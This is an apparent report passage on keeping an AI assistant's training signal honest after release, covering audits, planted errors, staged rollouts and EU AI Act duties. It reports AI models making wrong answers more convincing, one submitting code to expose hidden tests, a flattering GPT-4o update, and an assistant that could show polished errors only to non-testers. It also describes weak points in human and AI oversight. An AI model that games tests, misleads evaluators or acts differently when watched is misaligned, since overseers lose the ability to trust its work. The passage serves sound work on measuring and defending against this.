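This reply is strong in the hard-task example. Suppose users catch no errors, but a share g of the score comes from a grader that catches every error. Honest work then scores 0.95 − 0.3g and the polished wrong answer scores 1 − g, so honest work wins when g is above about 7%. The reply is weaker if polish also misleads the grader.

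| Polished wrong answers that the grader catches | Share of the score that must come from the grader |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 35% or fewer | No share is enough |

The table assumes that the grader still catches every ordinary error, but real graders differ widely in how close they come to this. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness, correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. However, training on a reward model built from the judgements of people with no time limit still made wrong answers more convincing. So did training on the two simplest programming tests, even though these are automatic. More capable models have also found ways around tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal information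 about a task's hidden tests.

Expert labels also depend on the people who give them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pairs of texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. It took between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the strength of the reward signal, but the standard measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, picking the highest-scoring of several answers was no better than picking at random, even though the scores kept improving.

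In the earlier model, raters misjudge a share (1 − v)/2 of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. This share is 21% at an average error rate of 2% and 42% at 1%. A rough comparison with Wu's figures suggests that the signal could lose much of its strength in that range without the usual measure showing it.

Paid raters have less reason than users to skip checks, because checking is their job, but they may get tired or distracted. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically record the question, the candidate answers and the rater's preference. A developer can't tell from these records whether a rater chose carefully or was tired at the end of a long shift.

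Tests and expert labels also cover some work much better than other work. A program can be run and a sum can be checked, but it may take years to learn whether a report on entering a new market was right. If most of the hard tasks users bring are like that report, a grader may determine much of the overall training score but very little of the score on those tasks.

The 7% figure also holds only if the grader judges a random sample of the hard tasks that users bring. Otherwise, an assistant that can distinguish users from testers could give its polished answers only to users.

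## Keeping the proxy valid after release

Suppose the company is about to release the version of its assistant that cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. Tests before release can't show how carefully users will check its answers, so the company has to find out during the release and be ready to reverse it. Seven procedures help, and their order matters because a forecast written after the results come in is of little use, and the company can't set up a control group once everyone has the new version.

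### Write down a forecast that could turn out wrong

Before release, the company records how it expects people to respond and what measurement would show it was wrong. For the assistant, the company might expect users to adjust sensibly to the lower error rate, catching 83% of errors and accepting 95.8% of answers.

An acceptance rate that is too high is the warning sign here. A rate of 99.2% would mean that users were accepting most of the wrong answers, but a team with no written limit would probably take it as good news. The company could decide in advance to pause the release if acceptance rises above 97%, until an audit finds the reason.

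Writing this down protects the company from reading ambiguous results in its own favour. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only after seeing good A/B results, and launched the update. The procedure takes a few days' work and sometimes delays the launch. It fails if the team moves the limit once the data arrive, or sets it where no plausible response would reach it. For example, all three responses that the company thought possible would have passed a limit of 99.5%.

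### Release in stages and keep a control group

The company gives the new version to a random 5% of users, then 25%, then nearly everyone, while another random 5%, the control group, keep the old version for at least six months. Comparing the two groups separates the shift caused by deployment from change that would have happened anyway. Suppose users caught 90% of errors before the release. Three months later, users of the new version catch 70% and the control group catches 80%. The release caused only half of the 20-point fall. The rest might come from hurried students who arrive during exam season.

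In the checking model, members of the control group spend about four minutes more on each answer, including checking and repairs, because they have the old version. Someone who asks ten questions a week therefore loses 40 minutes a week. The company also has to maintain two systems. If the control group's behaviour changes on the day of the release, its members have probably seen the new version or heard about it. If 20% of the control group leave and only 5% of the others do, the two groups are no longer comparable.

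AI companies release in stages, but mostly for reasons other than keeping a proxy valid. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update over two days in April 2025, watched it for two more and then took about 24 hours to withdraw it. Stages that short can expose a model that flatters people, but not a slow decline in how much users check its answers. OpenAI has since planned an extra "alpha" phase for some launches, in which users volunteer to test a model early. Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic than most users, so their reactions may not be typical.

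In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The Information reported that the government would approve access customer by customer, and that Anthropic had shared its Mythos model with selected partners in April. According to Fortune (2026), the government wanted to keep such capabilities from criminals and hostile states. A preview like this can limit misuse, but the partners officials approve are not a random sample, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the public will respond.

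For agents that act on their own, the stages can also be based on the type of action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without using evidence from one class to justify more authority in another. For example, a good record of editing files would not justify letting the agent delete databases.

### Audit a random sample without knowing what users decided

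An audit measures the goal directly. Someone with enough time and skill checks a random sample of answers in full, without knowing which version produced them or whether the user accepted them. An auditor who knows the user was satisfied may check less carefully.

Lijo recommends auditing both groups' finished work, because the old way of working also lets errors through and the comparison depends on the difference in error rates. If the new version saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

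The number of audits needed depends on the error rate being claimed. In the checking model, users can sensibly stop checking when the error rate is below q* = 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the rate were exactly that, the chance of n right answers in a row would be (1 − 5/590)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 352. So if there are no errors in 352 audits, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. For other target rates, the number of audits needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

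Auditing 352 answers at 30 minutes each takes 176 hours. The audit would also usually fail a good system. One with an error rate of 0.5% deserves to pass, but it would produce 352 answers without an error only 17% of the time. The company can allow an error or two if it audits more answers.

| Audits | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.25% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
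| 352 | 0 | 70% | 41% | 17% |
| 558 | 1 | 89% | 59% | 23% |
| 741 | 2 | 96% | 72% | 28% |

The company must choose one of these plans before it starts. A system with a 1% error rate would pass the first plan about 3% of the time, but if the company started again after each failure, the system would have a 26% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The audit count restarts when the model changes, because the earlier answers came from a different system. A company that audits 50 answers a week and releases a new version every four weeks never gets past 200 audits, and 200 clean audits show only that the rate is below 1.5%. It would have to audit 88 answers a week to finish before the next release.

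The count also restarts when the mix of questions changes. Suppose 2% of questions are about medicines, 40% of the answers to those are wrong, and all other answers are right. The overall error rate is 0.8%, so the system meets the target. If questions about medicines grow to 10% of the total, the error rate rises to 4% without any change to the model. At the original 2% share, a random sample of 352 answers would include only about seven on medicines, so the company should sample risky topics separately and weight the results by how common each topic is.

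### Plant known errors to measure the catch rate

Audits show how many errors escape, but they are a slow way to measure the share of errors that users catch. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 100 answers contains about two errors, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 points, as Jarmak points out. The company can instead plant known errors. If it plants 100 and users catch 80% of them, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

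Planting errors lets the company use the acceptance rate again. Users reject a share qv of answers, where q is the error rate and v is the share of errors they catch, so dividing the rejection rate by the measured v gives the error rate. If users reject 0.77% of answers and catch 15.3% of the planted errors, the error rate is about 5%, even though users accept more than 99% of answers.

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. Real weapons are very rare in luggage, and people miss rare targets more often. In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detected a smaller share of the targets and looked at fewer objects in each image when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored pictures of weapons and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.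 *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (2020)* reports that national and international rules require TIP and that it makes screeners more vigilant.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. An EU rule requires screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they score too low. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of these images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something no attacker would do, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. If screeners caught every such image because it looked fake, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be only 82%. They might also learn to look for signs of editing instead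 of weapons.

Convincing errors are also hard to write for text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work? (2026)* describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the models found them immediately. Harder errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* gives reason to expect that real errors are even harder to find. AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know, and training on human feedback favours work that looks correct. The company could plant errors that its own auditors have found in real answers, but this would leave out the errors they missed.

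The company also needs to know how often users reject good answers, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. *EduPanel (2026)* planted errors in an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They caught more errors when the AI had wrongly reported something (51%) than when it had missed something (40%). The error rate is (r − f)/(v − f), where r is the share of all answers that users reject, f is the share of good answers they reject, and v is the share of errors they catch. If experts like these rejected 12% of all outputs, the formula would give an error rate of 5.9%. If f were 11% instead of 10%, it would give 3.0%. So planted errors work well as a correction only when users rarely reject good answers.

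Users who know that some errors are planted may check more, as airports intend when they test screeners this way, and the measured catch rate is then too high for everyone else. The extra care may also fade, because users, unlike screeners, don't risk having to retrain when they miss a planted error. The company must reveal each planted error as soon as the user has decided, keep planted errors out of medical and legal answers, and accept some loss of trust.

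Audits can reveal that the planted errors are too easy to catch. If users reject 4% of answers and catch 80% of planted errors, the true error rate should be 5%, and 1% of answers should be errors that users missed. If auditors find that users missed errors in 3% of answers, users must be missing a much larger share of real errors than of planted ones.

### Make answers easier to check

Making checking faster can raise the catch rate, which measuring it doesn't do. In the checking model, faster checking lowers q*, the rate at which errors escape while users still check. A more accurate assistant leaves that rate unchanged. Suppose links to the exact passage in a source cut the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5. Then q* falls from 0.85% to 0.42%, and half as many errors escape. At an error rate of 5%, the best checking time also falls, from 8.9 minutes to 6.2.

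When errors are rarer, making checking easier can lead users to spend more time on it. At an error rate of 1%, easier checking raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes and the catch rate from 15% to 58%. Lijo notes that total cost falls in both cases, but a manager who saw only the extra minutes might remove the feature.

The evidence on explanations fits this model. *AI Watchdog (2026)* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. It also cites work in which splitting a data analysis into steps that users could edit helped them verify it.

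Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these functions reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. But people who performed better with a design tended to trust and like it less, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

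These prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, and three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* warns that too much disruption can overload people, worsen their work or reduce their trust.

The company should show a prompt only where errors do real harm. Suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds and raises the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.7. At an error rate of 5%, showing it on 200 answers takes users 67 minutes and catches one more error. That is worthwhile for business reports, where an escaped error wastes 590 minutes more than a caught one, but not for film trivia. Users who answer a prompt in a second or two, or paste in the same reason every time, have stopped thinking about it.

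Paying people to check the AI's work also has limits. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. It adds that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount.

### Retrain in partial steps

The company can damp the swings that full retraining on users' decisions can cause by moving only part of the way to the new data each time, though improvements then arrive more slowly. It should plot the audited error rate and the catch rate for each version to see whether the steps are small enough. Catch rates of 0.80, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.50 in successive versions are a clear warning, because they alternate in direction and the changes grow. If the control group shows the same swings, something other than retraining is causing them. Partial steps won't help if the readings keep moving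 in one direction by growing amounts, like the nightclub's forecasts. The company should then train on audited answers instead of acceptance.

### Announce changes, but not the details that help people game them

Lucas argued that people's responses are predictable only if they know the rules. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain the known limitations of each update.

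For an assistant, the most useful announcement is the audited error rate for each kind of question. But in the checking model, users who learn that the error rate has halved check less, and escaped errors rise from 0.4% of answers to 0.85%. The users are better off overall, because the time they save outweighs the harm from the extra errors, but a company that promised fewer errors would seem to have failed. Announcing a wrong rate is worse. Lijo found that an AI reviewer checked less and let more wrong figures through when its instructions gave the error rate as a tenth of its true value. The published rate should therefore come from audits of real questions, not from a test set.

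Openness also helps people who want to game the system. If sellers learn which features of a web page make the assistant recommend a product, they will add those features. Other readers need different information, so the company can publish error rates, known weaknesses and release dates while keeping its ranking rules and the position of planted errors secret. Secrecy won't work when the affected people have a right to know the rule, as loan applicants may. The lender then has to rely on features that are hard to fake. Gaming shows up as scores that improve soon after an announcement, among the people who gain from a better score, while the audited outcome stays the same.

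### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this a legal duty, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A general question-answering assistant is usually outside both groups.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of this tendency. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. Awareness alone is weak protection, since even prompts designed to make people think sometimes fail.

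*Article 15*, also on the European Commission's site, addresses feedback loops by requiring systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. As worded, this duty doesn't cover a system that stays fixed while its users check less. It is less clear whether the duty covers a company that retrains offline and releases each result as a new version.

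The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it, to monitor how it works, and to keep its logs for at least six months. A company that wants to study slow changes in how people check the system will need to keep the logs longer.

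The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26.

| Systems | Articles 14, 15 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a system could stay exempt even if its users' behaviour changed completely.

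The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for providers of AI in certain regulated products. But the monitoring is meant to show whether a system meets requirements that don't yet apply, so the duty's practical effect before 2027 or 2028 is uncertain.

### Where the procedures fail

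Short trials can miss slow changes in how users respond. If users take six months to move halfway from a catch rate of 0.9 to one of 0.6, a six-week trial would measure 0.85, which is hard to distinguish from no change. Fybish and Susnjak cite work by Khritankov which found that feedback loops may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time. Keeping the control group for a year or more helps, but by then the company will probably have released several newer versions, and the comparison will mix their effects.

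Some responses to a system appear only once it has many users. Suppose it costs a seller $500 to rewrite a web page so that the assistant recommends its product, and each user of the assistant is worth 5 cents to the seller. Rewriting pays once the assistant has more than 10,000 users. A trial with 5,000 users would find no gaming, but a full release to 100,000 would make it worthwhile for every such seller. Comparing the new version with a control group on the old one can't reveal this, because the old version reads the same web pages and gets worse too. Releasing in one language or country before the others gives a fairer comparison, though with so few to compare, local events can easily distort the results. Habits that spread among colleagues cause a similar problem, which the company can reduce by assigning whole workplaces to each version instead of individuals.

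An auditor short of time may ask an AI assistant to check the answers, and the assistant is likely to miss some of the errors that a related system made. If auditors miss 60% of errors, 352 clean audits show only that the true error rate is below about 2.1%, not the 0.85% they would show if auditors caught every error. AI companies already rely heavily on AI to review the work of AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's figures that its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, of which people read about 50. They also calculate that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

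*Flow-by-Flow* argues that handing verification to AI only moves the problem, because somebody must then verify the verifier, and the chain ends with a person who has limited time. That person may do best to check a small random sample against the original sources, without AI help. The company can then compare the results with the AI-assisted auditors' conclusions about the same answers. It should also plant errors in the auditors' queue, since auditors who rarely find errors have the same reason as users to stop looking.
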